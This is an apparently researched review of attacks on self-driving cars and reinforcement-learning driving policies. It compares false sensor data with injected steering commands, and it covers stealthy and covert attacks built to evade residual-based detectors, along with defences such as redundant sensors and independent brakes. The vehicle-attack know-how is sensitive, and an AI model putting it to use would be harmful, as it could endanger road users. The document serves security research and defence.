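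SIB's developers also used it to create false stop signs. In individual frames, this worked only about a third as often as hiding a sign. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, they estimated a success rate of 87.6%, nearly twice the rate for hiding. Against unfamiliar detectors, the estimates were 64.2% for creating a sign and 12.4% for hiding one.

Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, though, because the one car that did not remember signs also resisted all six attacks on it. Poor transfer from one detector to another probably contributed too.

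On the commercial cars, Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that hide signs, so the effect on false signs deserves more attention. If a car remembers any sign after seeing it for one second, a deception much shorter than Peri and Wool's 2.5 seconds might be enough to stop it, at least if the car brakes for signs without the driver's involvement.

### Attacks designed to survive fusion

Attackers can also plan for fusion, as in several examples that Zhang and colleagues describe. Cao and colleagues designed a physical object that camera and lidar both fail to detect, so neither sensor can correct the other. Hallyburton and colleagues attacked only the lidar, but placed the false points so that the lidar's error dominated the combined result.

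Shen and colleagues attacked fusion in localisation. This kind of software usually gives more weight to the sensor that is more certain at the time. With only satellite positioning and lidar, the weight on the satellite position is

*w = (1/σ_s²) / (1/σ_s² + 1/σ_l²)*,

where *σ_s* and *σ_l* are the typical errors of the satellite receiver and the lidar. Suppose these are 1 metre and 0.1 metres. The satellite position then gets a weight of about 1%, and an attacker who shifts it by 1 metre moves the car's estimate by only 1 centimetre. If the lidar is struggling and its typical error rises to 2 metres, the weight rises to 80%, and the same attack moves the estimate by 80 centimetres. That is more than enough to put the car over a lane line.

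Shen and colleagues made the car leave the road despite sensor fusion by waiting for moments when the satellite position could override the other sensors. The attacker has to spoof the signal continuously while the error grows, which Zhang and colleagues consider the main difficulty.

Fusion may also give little protection when a single neural network learns both to combine the sensors and to drive. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two such agents in CARLA, Transfuser and Interfuser, which both use cameras and lidar. The attacks corrupted only the camera images. One blurred them to imitate the effect of sound on a camera's stabiliser.

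The results use the Leaderboard's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each offence. A collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, a collision with a vehicle by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7.

| Images blurred | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26 |
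| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Transfuser's score of 18 corresponds to hitting two vehicles and a pedestrian, even though three quarters of its images and all of its lidar data were intact. Interfuser coped better with occasional blurring, probably because a separate safety controller limits what its network can do. That controller also made Interfuser so cautious that it ran out of time even when it wasn't attacked, which is why its normal score is only 74.

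A low score does not always mean a crash. Under severe simulated electromagnetic interference, Transfuser scored 0.3 because it got stuck after about 3 metres, with no recorded offence. When the same interference affected only every fourth image, Transfuser scored a perfect 100, and mild interference at that rate raised Interfuser's score from 74 to 100. Sahu and colleagues used a single route of 1,130 metres, so chance probably had a large effect on individual scores. The collapse under continuous blurring is too large to attribute to chance, and it is good evidence that adding a lidar does not by itself protect an agent from a badly corrupted camera. However, the researchers corrupted the images in software, so the result does not show that an attacker could blur a passing car's cameras so thoroughly.

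### A screen on the car in front

A printed patch is in view for only a few seconds and cannot change if the car corrects itself. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by showing the pattern on a screen at the back of another vehicle. The attacker drives this vehicle about 12 metres ahead of the victim's car and tracks the car with a rear-facing camera. Software selects from a set of patterns, each designed to make the victim's car steer at a particular angle. If the car turns too little, the screen switches to a pattern that produces a sharper turn.

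The attacker aims to divert the victim to a different destination without a crash. Sun and colleagues tried this in CARLA on 39 routes with one to three junctions, where the attacker's intended route differed from the victim's navigation route. They succeeded on 34 of the 39 routes both against TCP and against SimLingo, a newer agent based on a vision-language model. Across the two agents, they succeeded on 25 of 26 attempts with one junction and 20 of 26 with three, since each junction gives the victim another chance to return to its own route.

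TCP is one of the agents that Wong and colleagues could not steer off course. The constant feedback probably explains part of the difference, because the attacker can correct a failed turn before the victim recovers. But the two studies used different versions of TCP and of the simulator, so the rule that protected TCP in the earlier study may have been absent or less strict in the later one. The victim might also sometimes follow a vehicle with a blank screen, and the success rates do not separate this from the effect of the patterns. It remains unclear whether feedback is enough to defeat the positioning rule until someone runs the moving-screen attack against an agent with that rule switched on.

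In most of the simulated attacks, the attacker had a copy of the victim's neural network. Patterns designed for one version of TCP also worked on two others. In tests of those two versions on four routes, the victim completed 79% to 100% of the attacker's route. The attack failed in 3 of 14 combinations of weather and lighting, twice because of heavy rain and once because low sunlight reflected off the screen. A defence that smooths suspicious parts of the image reduced successful diversions from 13 to 9 out of 14, although in most of the additional cases where the attack failed, the victim drifted off the attacker's route only near the end.

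Sun and colleagues also tested the patterns outside the simulator, using two small model cars indoors and a phone as the screen. TCP controlled the victim car, which was supposed to drive straight ahead. In one room, the car steered an average of 20.5 degrees left when the phone showed the "left" pattern and 13.1 degrees right when it showed the "right" pattern. This is evidence that the patterns work through a real camera, but the car had no route to return to and no junctions or traffic to deal with.

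Full-size driverless taxis would be harder to divert. Many have lidar and detailed maps, which neither TCP nor SimLingo uses, and a taxi company can see when a car leaves its planned route. Unlike most sensor attacks, however, this one doesn't need any single error to be large or last very long. The victim obeyed every red light in the tests and braked hard less often than without the attack, so software that checks only for dangerous driving would probably not detect the attack.

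## What does each attack achieve once it is in place?

Suppose one attacker can already falsify a car's position reading and another can already interfere with its steering commands. Lane keeping is a good task for comparing their effects because a few short equations describe how the car responds.

### False steering and false position in the same lane

Let *y* be the car's distance to the left of the lane's centre, in metres, and *p* its heading relative to the lane, in radians. On a straight road and for small angles,

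*y′ = vp* and *p′ = (v/L)δ*,

where the prime means rate of change, *v* is the speed, *L* is the distance between the axles and *δ* is the angle of the front wheels. A car that points left drifts left, and turning the wheels changes where it points. A simple lane-keeping controller steers against both errors: *δ = −k₁y − k₂p*, where *k₁* and *k₂* set how strongly it reacts.

Adding a constant steering error *d* gives *δ = −k₁y − k₂p + d*. The car settles when *y* and *p* stop changing. The first equation then gives *p* = 0 and the second gives *δ* = 0, so *y = d/k₁*. If *k₁* is 0.02 radians per metre, an error of 1° (0.0175 radians) leaves the car about 0.87 metres off centre. As the car drifts, the controller steers back harder until its correction cancels the error.

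An attacker who falsifies the position reading makes the controller work with *y + b* instead of *y*. The car settles when *y + b* = 0, so *y = −b*. If the false reading puts the car half a metre too far left, the car moves half a metre to the right. Making the controller stronger by doubling *k₁* would halve the effect of a steering error, but it would not reduce this shift. Lesi and colleagues found the same effect in a lane-keeping simulation, where a false reading of 0.2 metres shifted the car by 0.2 metres.

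Many controllers also have an integral term, which adds up the error over time and steers harder the longer the error lasts: *δ = −k₁y − k₂p − k₃∫y dt*. The car can then settle only where the measured *y* is zero, since otherwise the integral keeps changing. This removes the 0.87-metre offset but doesn't correct the false position, because in that attack the measured *y* is zero when the car is in the wrong place.

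An attacker can partly get around the integral term by making the steering error grow. An error that grows at rate *r* leaves an offset of *r/k₃* until the steering reaches its limit. *Cyber-Resilient Data-Driven Event-Triggered Secure Control for Autonomous Vehicles Under False Data Injection* (2025) proposes a more elaborate correction, in which software estimates the false part of the steering command and compensates for it. The method assumes the false part is limited in size.

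### Replacing the command

These corrections work only if the genuine command still reaches the wheels. If the attacker replaces it with a constant angle *c*, *δ = c* and the car's position no longer affects the steering. A car that starts in the centre of the lane then follows the curve *y = v²ct²/2L*.

If an attacker replaces the steering command with 1°, a car travelling at 72 km/h with 2.7 metres between its axles moves 1.3 metres sideways in one second and 5.2 metres in two. If the attacker instead adds 1° to the genuine command, the car never moves more than 0.87 metres sideways, provided *k₂* is large enough to prevent overshooting. The controller calculates ever stronger corrections in both cases, but they have no effect when the attacker replaces the command.

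Forged messages often arrive alongside genuine ones, and the result is then somewhere in between. In another simulation by Lesi and colleagues, the attacker sent steering commands ten times as often as the controller did. The actuator carried out both, and the car left its lane. If the false command is in force 90% of the time, the average steering angle is 0.9 times the false command plus 0.1 times the genuine one. The offset in the simple model becomes *9c/k₁*, or 7.9 metres for 1°. The controller still influences the steering, but not enough to keep the car on the road.

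Replacing the command is therefore the most direct way to make a car leave its lane quickly. A false position reading is slower, because the car moves only as fast as its own software corrects the supposed error. But an attacker who can keep changing *b* can make the car follow those changes. *Towards Adversarial Control Loops in Sensor Attacks* (Tu, Rampazzi and Hei, 2022) demonstrated this kind of control on a self-balancing scooter. The attack system tracked the scooter's response and adjusted the false signal accordingly, without access to the scooter's internal data.

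### Comparing predicted and measured motion

A car can detect both attacks by predicting its own motion and comparing the prediction with new sensor measurements. The software makes the prediction from its last estimate of position and heading and the latest command. The difference between the prediction and the measurements, called the residual, is never exactly zero because sensors are noisy and the model of the car's motion is imperfect. The detector therefore raises an alarm only when the residual is larger than normal.

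In the example above, a steering error of 1° initially turns the car 7.4° per second faster than its software predicts. A motion sensor could detect the extra rotation well before the car was 0.87 metres off centre. A sudden half-metre jump in the position reading is just as suspicious, because a car can't move that far sideways in a hundredth of a second.

In *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and Shi describe actuator attacks as harder to detect than sensor attacks because they do not directly affect the measurements. Whether they are harder to detect depends on which command the detector uses to predict the car's motion. If it uses the command that the driving software intended, a false command produces a residual. If it reads commands from the car's network, it may use the attacker's command and correctly predict where the car will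 go.

Lesi and colleagues ran into the second problem when they injected steering commands and the car left its lane while the residual stayed normal. They solved this by adding a second check, which calculates what the controller should have commanded and compares that with the messages on the network. The calculation is easy for a simple lane-keeping controller, but for a large neural network that drives the whole car, it would probably require a second trusted computer running the same software.

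Their method also could not always distinguish between attacks. On a test bench with a small electric motor, falsifying the speed inside the sensor's ECU produced the same pattern of alarms as falsifying the command inside the actuator's ECU. The distinction matters because a car can ignore a bad sensor but can't steer properly without a working actuator.

*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses several sensors to distinguish control attacks from sensor attacks. Its detector considers several hypotheses at once, each assuming that some sensors are correct and the others may be wrong. For each hypothesis, it calculates which false commands and false readings would explain the robot's motion, then picks the hypothesis that fits best. Because the method does not rely on a majority vote, it can work even when two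 of three sensors are wrong.

The detector was tested on a small indoor robot with a wheel sensor, a lidar and an indoor positioning system, in 11 runs with attacks and 9 without. False alarm and missed attack rates both averaged less than 1%, and the detector took about 0.4 seconds on average to detect an attack. In the lane-keeping example, the replaced command would move the car about 0.2 metres in that time, so a similar delay in a car could leave time to respond.

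However, the robot travelled at only 5 centimetres per second, and the attacks were obvious. One changed each wheel's speed setting by 6,000 units when the normal setting was 7,000. The method also assumes that the computer running the detector is secure and that at least one sensor is giving correct readings.

### Attacks designed to avoid detection

Wang, Li and Shi tested a much more careful attacker, which altered a simulated vehicle's speed and steering commands. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, and rewarded it for pushing the vehicle off its path, using little effort and not triggering the detector. The detector caught only 7–8% of the attack instances in one scenario and 13–15% in the other.

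These results are evidence that a trained attacker can often evade one detector in a simple simulation. They don't show that false commands are harder to detect than false measurements, because the study did not test sensor attacks. The attacker trained against the detector it later faced, and the simulated vehicle located itself by measuring the distance and direction to a single landmark. The paper is very short and does not give the detector's false-alarm rate. If the 7–15% refers to individual time steps, a long attack would probably set off at least one alarm, but a car could act on that alarm only if false ones were rare.

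Sensor attacks can be just as hard to detect. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulates an attacker inside the car who changes only the reported lane position. The attacker records normal driving to learn how that reading usually changes, then sends plausible values with a gradually increasing error. The error enters the car's position estimate, and the controller moves the car to correct it.

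The car strayed up to 1.25 metres from its intended path, enough to leave a lane that allowed 0.9 metres on either side. It was outside the lane for 9.2 of the 9.6 seconds of the attack. The researchers set their detectors to raise an alarm on 1% of normal samples, and no detector raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of samples during the attack. Cruder attacks, such as sending random values, set off the best detector on 66–100% of samples, but some of these moved the car much farther. Freezing the position reading sent it 64 metres off course, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden may have to settle for a smaller effect.

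The simulated vehicle weighed 380 kilograms and travelled at 20 km/h, so the distances may not apply to an ordinary car on a motorway. None of the detectors had a second, independent measurement of the car's position in its lane. A camera or lidar that the attacker did not control would probably have exposed an error of more than a metre.

Control theorists have worked out which hidden attacks different kinds of access allow. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (Eslami, Yu and Pirani, 2026) analyses three of these attacks and simulates each on a model of a 2017 hatchback.

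In a replay attack, the attacker records sensor data during normal driving and plays it back later while sending false steering commands. The attacker needs no model of the car, but the recording has to match what the car is supposed to be doing. For example, data recorded on a straight road would look wrong on a bend.

A zero-dynamics attack uses only false commands, chosen so that the resulting motion does not appear in the measurements. If the car measures only how fast it is turning, an attacker can hide some sideways slipping, but the slipping dies away within about a second. If the car measures only sideways acceleration, the hidden motion can grow, but only when the rear tyres grip too weakly compared with the front ones. By the formula in the paper, the hatchback's rear tyres would have to lose about 23% of their cornering stiffness for this to happen. If the car measures both, the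 attack is impossible in this model. A standard motion sensor provides both measurements, so this attack seems easy to prevent.

The covert attack is the most powerful of the three. The attacker adds a false steering command, uses a model of the car to calculate its effect, and subtracts that effect from the sensor data. The controller receives the measurements it would have received without the attack, so it doesn't correct the error. In the lane-keeping example, an added error of 1° would move the car 5.2 metres in two seconds, as far as if the attacker had replaced the command.

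A covert attacker needs a good model of the car and access to both the commands and the sensor data. In the simulation, the falsified data still differed slightly from normal because the attacker's model was simpler than the simulated car. The attack may also become detectable if it reaches a steering or tyre limit the attacker did not know about. But someone who has compromised the right part of the car could have both kinds of access, and would have no reason to choose between attacking sensors and attacking commands.

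### Clean sensors, command limits and independent brakes

Redundant sensors are the most useful protection against false measurements, if the car can tell which ones to trust. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) describes software that identifies the sensors under attack, stops using them and reconstructs the missing information from earlier data. The software saved drones and ground robots from attacks on several sensors in 93% of cases.

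An older method ignored every sensor as soon as it detected an attack. In one test, a drone using this method climbed to 18 metres instead of stopping at 10, because it could no longer measure its height. Keeping the sensors that are not under attack is therefore much better than ignoring them all and navigating from memory. However, neither method would help a car whose steering commands an attacker had replaced, because the car could not steer back into its lane even if accurate sensors showed that it was leaving.

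Limits on steering and acceleration apply to both attacks if they are checked close enough to the actuators, but they mostly delay the effect. The replaced steering command of 1° moves the car one metre sideways in about 0.9 seconds, roughly as fast as openpilot allows at its strongest steering. An attacker who sends commands from a point between the check and the actuators avoids the limits.

Independent emergency brakes can prevent collisions even when the main driving software is wrong. Chen, Xiao and colleagues tested this with openpilot in a driving simulator (*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, 2025). They altered the output of its perception software by amounts that earlier studies had achieved with patches. In some runs they falsified the distance to the car ahead, and in others the curve that openpilot should follow. Every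 run without an intervention ended in an accident.

| What could intervene | Accidents prevented: false distance | Accidents prevented: false curve |
|---|---|---|
| Driver with a 2.5-second reaction time | 40% | 48% |
| Driver with a 1-second reaction time | 53% | 78% |
| Emergency braking that used the false data | 19% | 40% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% |

Giving the emergency brakes their own sensor made them five times as effective against a false distance. It made almost no difference when the car was steering out of its lane, because emergency braking is designed to prevent collisions with whatever is ahead.

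Combining protections did not always help. When the attack falsified both distance and curve, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding command limits and emergency braking reduced this to 50–52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to emergency braking overriding the driver. But the driver with command limits and no emergency braking prevented only 38%, so emergency braking can't fully explain the drop.

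### Can the driver take over?

Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the safety of a supervised system depends on whether the driver can intervene effectively. To do that, the driver has to notice the problem, react in time and have controls that still work.

Drivers have the least time to react when an attack changes the steering. In *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) altered openpilot's steering, brake and accelerator commands in simulation. Attacks on steering alone created a hazard, such as leaving the lane, after an average of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react and prevented none of these hazards. Attacks on the accelerator took longer to create a hazard, and when the false acceleration was strong enough to notice, the driver prevented 83% of the hazards.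 But the driver's emergency stop often created a new hazard, such as a stationary car in the middle of a lane.

With gentler false commands, the simulated driver prevented almost nothing, even when there was enough time. Real drivers would probably do better, because the simulated one reacted to warnings and to unusual speed, braking, acceleration or steering, but not to the sight of the car crossing a lane line or getting too close to the vehicle ahead. Zhou and colleagues also left out emergency braking and openpilot's separate hardware checks.

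We can't conclude from the two simulations that drivers cope better with false perception than with false commands. In the later study, the driver did respond to an approaching lane line, and the simulator and attacks were different too, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results came from the type of attack.

A better reason to expect drivers to have more trouble with false commands is that an attacker who sends them directly to the steering or brakes doesn't need the driving system to be on. The researchers who steered a Tesla with a gamepad could do so with Autopilot off, and those who attacked the Jeep disabled its brakes. If an attacker has fooled openpilot's camera, however, the driver can end the attack's effect by pressing the brake pedal. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, openpilot's hardware then stops passing on driving commands.

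Torque limits and a mechanical brake pedal still help a driver in that situation, but a driverless taxi has to respond without one. If it detects false data from one sensor, it can rely on the others to slow down. If an attacker controls its steering, it needs a way to brake that the attacker can't block.

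## How do machine-learning researchers model the two kinds of attack?

Machine-learning researchers usually reduce a self-driving car to a policy, a function that takes in a description of the situation and outputs a driving command. They often train the policy by reinforcement learning, rewarding progress and penalizing collisions. An attacker can change either the policy's input or its output.

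### Errors before and after the policy

Let *s* be the true situation and *π(s)* the command the policy chooses for it. In an observation perturbation, the attacker adds an error *e* to the policy's input, so the car executes *π(s + e)*. In an action perturbation, the policy receives the true input, but the attacker adds an error *d* to its output, so the car executes *π(s) + d*.

Researchers also limit the size of the error, because every policy fails against an attacker who can do anything. The limit usually applies to each number separately. If an image has brightness values from 0 to 255, a limit of 2 lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than 2. A limit of 1° on steering lets the attacker turn the wheels up to 1° left or right of the angle the policy outputs.

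Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) stress in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that an observation perturbation does not change the true situation. A false satellite reading, for example, does not by itself move the car. An attacker who alters the road surface does change the true situation, and Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) treat such changes to the environment as a separate kind of attack in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

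### Learning to choose the worst false observation

The first attacks on reinforcement-learning policies appeared in 2017. Demontis and colleagues trace the idea to 2004 and 2005, when researchers crafted spam e-mails and other inputs that machine-learning classifiers got wrong. Many early attacks on policies worked the same way, choosing the most disruptive error for one frame at a time. But the error that most disrupts the current command may not do the most damage over a whole journey.

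Zhang, Chen and colleagues planned the whole attack by treating the choice of errors against a fixed policy as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which the attacker gains whatever reward the policy loses. Standard training software can solve this problem, and the attacker needs to run the policy but doesn't need to know its internal workings. An earlier attack on simulated legged robots had cut the reward to less than a tenth of normal, while the learned attack made the robots move in the opposite direction.

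Policies that don't use neural networks can also have this weakness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a policy that was a table listing the best move for each square of a small grid, with one target and several traps. Without an attack, the policy always reached the target. The attacker could misreport the position by only one square, but this repeatedly sent the policy into a trap.

A policy with memory can do better, because it can check whether a reported position fits its previous moves. In the robot tests, neural networks with memory were more robust than networks without it when both were trained against a learned attacker.

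### From faulty motors to hostile commands

Research on action perturbations covers faulty machinery as well as attackers. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) proposed two models, which Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*. In the first, the machine executes the attacker's command with a fixed probability *α* and its own command otherwise. In the second, it always executes a mixture, *(1 − α)a + αa′*, where *a* is its own command and *a′* is the attacker's. Both are reasonable models of forged CAN messages that compete with genuine ones.

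*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of using a limited attack budget. A short-sighted attacker has a separate limit for each moment and chooses the error that looks worst at that moment. A far-sighted attacker has one budget for a longer period and uses a simulation to decide when to use it. With the same total budget, the far-sighted attacker did significantly more damage. This makes sense for driving too, since a small steering error is much more dangerous beside an oncoming lorry than on an empty road.

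*Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) used the short-sighted attack to train a more robust policy for a simulated lunar lander. A score above 2.5 meant a clean landing with the engines off, and a score below 1 meant that the lander had crashed or flown away. The attack cut an ordinary policy's average score from 2.21 to 0.74. A policy trained under attack scored 2.39 when attacked and 2.21 when not. But when the researchers limited the attack differently, the same kind of training reduced the score in normal conditions to 1.74.

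Nie and colleagues avoid having to train an attacker at all. Their software rates each command by assuming that the next one will go as badly as the limit allows:

*Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[min Q(s′, a′ + d)]*.

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, *s′* and *a′* are the next situation and command, and *E* is the average over chance outcomes. The minimum is over every permitted error *d*. Because the same rule applies at every later step, *Q* comes to measure how well the policy does against the best possible attacker.

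### Where the two lines stand in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still pay far more attention to observation attacks than to attacks on commands. Of the 50 recent attacks that Demontis and colleagues list, only those by Xiao and colleagues and Lee and colleagues alter the commands of a trained policy. Nie and colleagues call robustness to false commands "less explored". *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), which is about training robots to cope with weakened actuators, notes that many earlier methods deal with false inputs instead.

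Newer observation attacks are timed more selectively. In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker to alter observations only when a crash was likely. In most of their tests on simulated left turns across traffic, the attacker caused collisions more than 90% of the time while altering an average of three observations.

Some attacks no longer rely on small changes to pixels. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that software can easily clean up such changes by comparing each image with earlier ones, and proposed altering the meaning of the image instead. In *STA*, Xiong and Chang (2026) delay some of the data without changing its content. Their attacker replaces either the camera image or the numerical data, such as speed, with the version from ten steps earlier, so the two inputs are genuine but no longer come from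 the same moment.

Xiong and Chang used the CARLA simulator to test how several driving policies respond when an attacker delays their inputs at chosen moments. For one standard policy, the delays raised the collision rate from 6.8% to 35.6%, while an attack that altered the input values raised it to 16.8%. Delaying one input at random moments did not increase collisions, so the attack depended on timing. For a policy based on a vision-language model, the collision rate rose from 2% to 62%. However, the attacker intervened about 24 to 27 times in runs of at most 50 steps, which is a lot of access. Another policy was more vulnerable to altered values (32.2%) than to delays (18.6%), so testing only one kind of observation attack can miss a serious weakness.

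*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) studies false commands in drones. The attacker overwrites a command in the computer's memory after the policy has written it and before the motors carry it out. Every check on the policy's input still gives a normal result. The paper's defence is a second, small neural network between the policy and the motors, which uses the drone's recent motion to correct each command.

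When the attacker corrupted one of four commands, drones with this defence completed 95% of missions and never crashed. Drones with an ordinary policy completed 40%. Drones with a policy designed to withstand false sensor data completed only 50% and crashed in 36%. When the attacker corrupted all four commands, drones with the new defence completed 67% of missions and the others completed none. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the attacker cannot modify the correcting network. An attacker who could overwrite its output would presumably bypass the defence.

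### Is it realistic to change the policy's input?

Researchers disagree about which of these attackers could exist outside a simulator. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* justifies observation attacks by pointing to weaknesses in sensors and communication channels. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes altering an agent's observations from the environment as more realistic than altering its internal state. Gleave and colleagues (2019) assume a more restricted attacker, who cannot edit the victim's observations and can only act in the same environment, much as another driver could.

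Xiao and colleagues describe how an attacker could change images, either with malware in the image-processing software or by interfering with a wireless link between a robot and its computer. The attacker could also change commands through a compromised actuator or a flaw in a Bluetooth connection. The wireless argument fits a remotely controlled robot better than a car, whose steering commands normally travel over internal wiring. Of the 12 attacks they compare, Xiao and colleagues classify only the one on the environment as physically feasible, so their work gives no reason to consider observation attacks more realistic than action attacks.

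Both models are also worth studying without any attacker. Satellite positions and other sensor readings contain errors, and motors do not execute commands perfectly. A policy that tolerates the worst small error will also tolerate ordinary errors of the same size. But this argument is about reliability and gives little evidence about what an attacker would find easiest.

### Four assumptions about the attacker

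*Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) identifies four assumptions common in published attacks on self-driving software, though not every attack needs all four.

- **Model parameters:** the attacker knows the neural network's internal values. Manufacturers keep these secret.
- **Model output:** the attacker can give the network test inputs and see its answers. This may require a copy of the target car's recognition software.
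- **Direct input:** the attacker can change the data between the sensor and the network. This requires control of the car's internal network.
- **Physical implementation:** the attacker can place a pattern in the real world. This requires knowing where the car will drive, and the pattern has to work in the conditions there.

The usual argument that sensors are easier to attack relies on physical attacks, such as putting up a poster beside a road, which anyone can do. But a poster cannot change every pixel of a camera image by a tiny, precisely chosen amount, because most of those pixels show the sky, the road and other vehicles. To do that, an attacker has to alter the image after the camera produces it, as the direct-input assumption allows.

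In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) calculated a single faint pattern that changes both steering and speed when added to the frames of a driving video. They assume an attacker who knows everything about the neural network and can edit the video. The method is useful for finding weaknesses, but an attacker who can edit a car's video already has access to the car's internal systems, as does one who injects commands.

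The term "black-box" refers to what the attacker knows, not what the attacker can change, so calling an attack black-box does not solve this problem. Fan and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker has no information about the policy's internal structure, but the attacker can still read and alter the policy's observations. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) requires even less knowledge, only recordings of the task being done safely. But during the attack, the attacker reads the current observation at every step and sends the policy an altered one.

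In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) criticise attacks that require full knowledge of the network as impractical. Their attacker still has access to the gradients of a large part of the network, which show how its output responds to a change in each pixel. This assumption matters less because their altered images also worked on other models. They also mention that attackers could inject digital noise through the networks that connect cars to one another and to roadside equipment, but a car's own camera images do not normally travel over those networks.

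| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Keung and colleagues | Everything about the network | The frames of the video |
| Zeng and colleagues | Gradients of part of the network | The camera image |
| Fan and colleagues | The policy's observations and commands | The policy's input at a few chosen moments |
| *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* | Recordings of safe behaviour and the current observation | The policy's input at every step |
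| Xiong and Chang | The policy's observations and commands | When camera or numerical data arrive |
| Lee and colleagues | Everything about the network, plus its training environment | The commands |

All six attackers need access to data inside the system. In a real car, tampering with camera images might require different access from tampering with steering commands, since the two often travel over separate connections. Which is easier to reach depends on the car's wiring and software, not on the fact that cameras face the public road.

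Once inside, an attacker may find it simpler to send false commands than to alter images. The attacker needs to know the format of a steering message, but not how a neural network will respond to millions of pixel values. Learning that from the network's outputs alone can be slow. One method that Xiao and colleagues tested changes each input value up and down separately, which takes *2n* trials for *n* values. A small greyscale frame of 200 by 100 pixels would need 40,000 trials. They made the attack fast enough for real time by calculating the error on a few frames and reusing it on later ones.

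### What the size limits leave out

A limit on the size of the error also excludes some realistic attacks. A sticker covering 1% of an image changes few pixels, but it may change them from black to white. A policy that tolerates changes of 2 brightness levels in every pixel might still fail against the sticker. It might also fail against a laser that makes a wall 60 metres away appear 15 metres away. The pixel-level model therefore gives attackers more access than they have from the roadside, but rules out many of the large, local changes they could make from there.

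The usual action model has a similar gap. An attacker who injects a steering command can request any angle that the steering ECU will accept, so *d* can be very large. Lee and colleagues suggest that the limit could represent the energy needed to influence an actuator, or how noticeable the attack is. A small limit is therefore reasonable for modeling a worn motor or an attacker trying to avoid detection, but poor for modeling an attacker who wants an immediate crash.

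Demontis and colleagues found that few attacks on reinforcement-learning policies consider what is physically possible, only a minority are black-box, and most were never tried on a real car. Researchers had evaluated very few defences on driving tasks and none on a real vehicle. By comparison, research on physical patches includes at least some closed-loop tests with real cameras.

### When tolerance of false commands covers false observations

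The two models are mathematically related. Suppose the policy has no memory, so its command depends only on its present input. Suppose also that changing the input by *e* never changes the command by more than *K* times the size of *e*:

*‖π(s + e) − π(s)‖ ≤ K‖e‖*.

Mathematicians call such a policy *K*-Lipschitz. Xiong and Chang use this inequality to limit how much a delayed sensor reading can change a command.

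If an attacker falsifies the observation by *e*, the car executes *π(s + e)* instead of *π(s)*. Adding *d = π(s + e) − π(s)* to the command would have exactly the same effect, and the size of that change, *‖d‖*, is at most *K‖e‖*. Falsifying the observation doesn't change the car's true situation, so the car's next position is also the same under both attacks. The same argument applies at every later step of the journey.

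Every observation attack with errors up to *ε* therefore has a matching action attack with errors up to *Kε*. If the car survives all action attacks of that size, including ones that change from moment to moment, it survives all observation attacks of size *ε*.

In the lane-keeping example, the controller steers back by 0.02 radians for every metre the car seems to be from the lane's centre, so *K* is 0.02 radians per metre for position errors. A position error of half a metre therefore changes the steering by at most 0.01 radians, or about 0.57°. If a car stays in its lane despite any steering error of up to 0.01 radians, it will also do so despite any position error of up to half a metre.

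The reverse is not true. A policy that always steers straight ahead has *K* = 0, so false observations cannot affect it, but a false command can still turn the car. More realistically, driving software might limit steering to 2° on a motorway. False observations cannot make it exceed that limit, but an attacker who injects commands after the software applies the limit can turn the wheels further. The drone results are consistent with this, since the policy designed to withstand false sensor data did only slightly better than an ordinary one against false commands.

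Studying only action attacks may not be a practical way to protect against observation attacks, because *K* may be enormous for a neural network. In one example from Zhang, Keung and colleagues, a change too faint to see, with a limit of 2, moved the predicted steering angle from 0.1° to 21°. For that network, *K* is at least 20.9 divided by 2, or about 10.5° per unit of change. A guarantee against action attacks would cover that change only if the car could tolerate every steering error up to at least 20.9°. If that were the angle of the front wheels, a constant error of that size would put the lane-keeping car about 18 metres off centre.

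Even the true value of *K* may overstate the danger. It describes the network's most sensitive possible input, and a particular journey may include nothing like it. It also allows errors that no false observation could cause, because an action attacker can choose any *d* up to *Kε* at any moment, while an observation attacker can only produce commands that the policy would give for some nearby input. A car can therefore fail the action test and still be safe against every observation attack of the relevant size.

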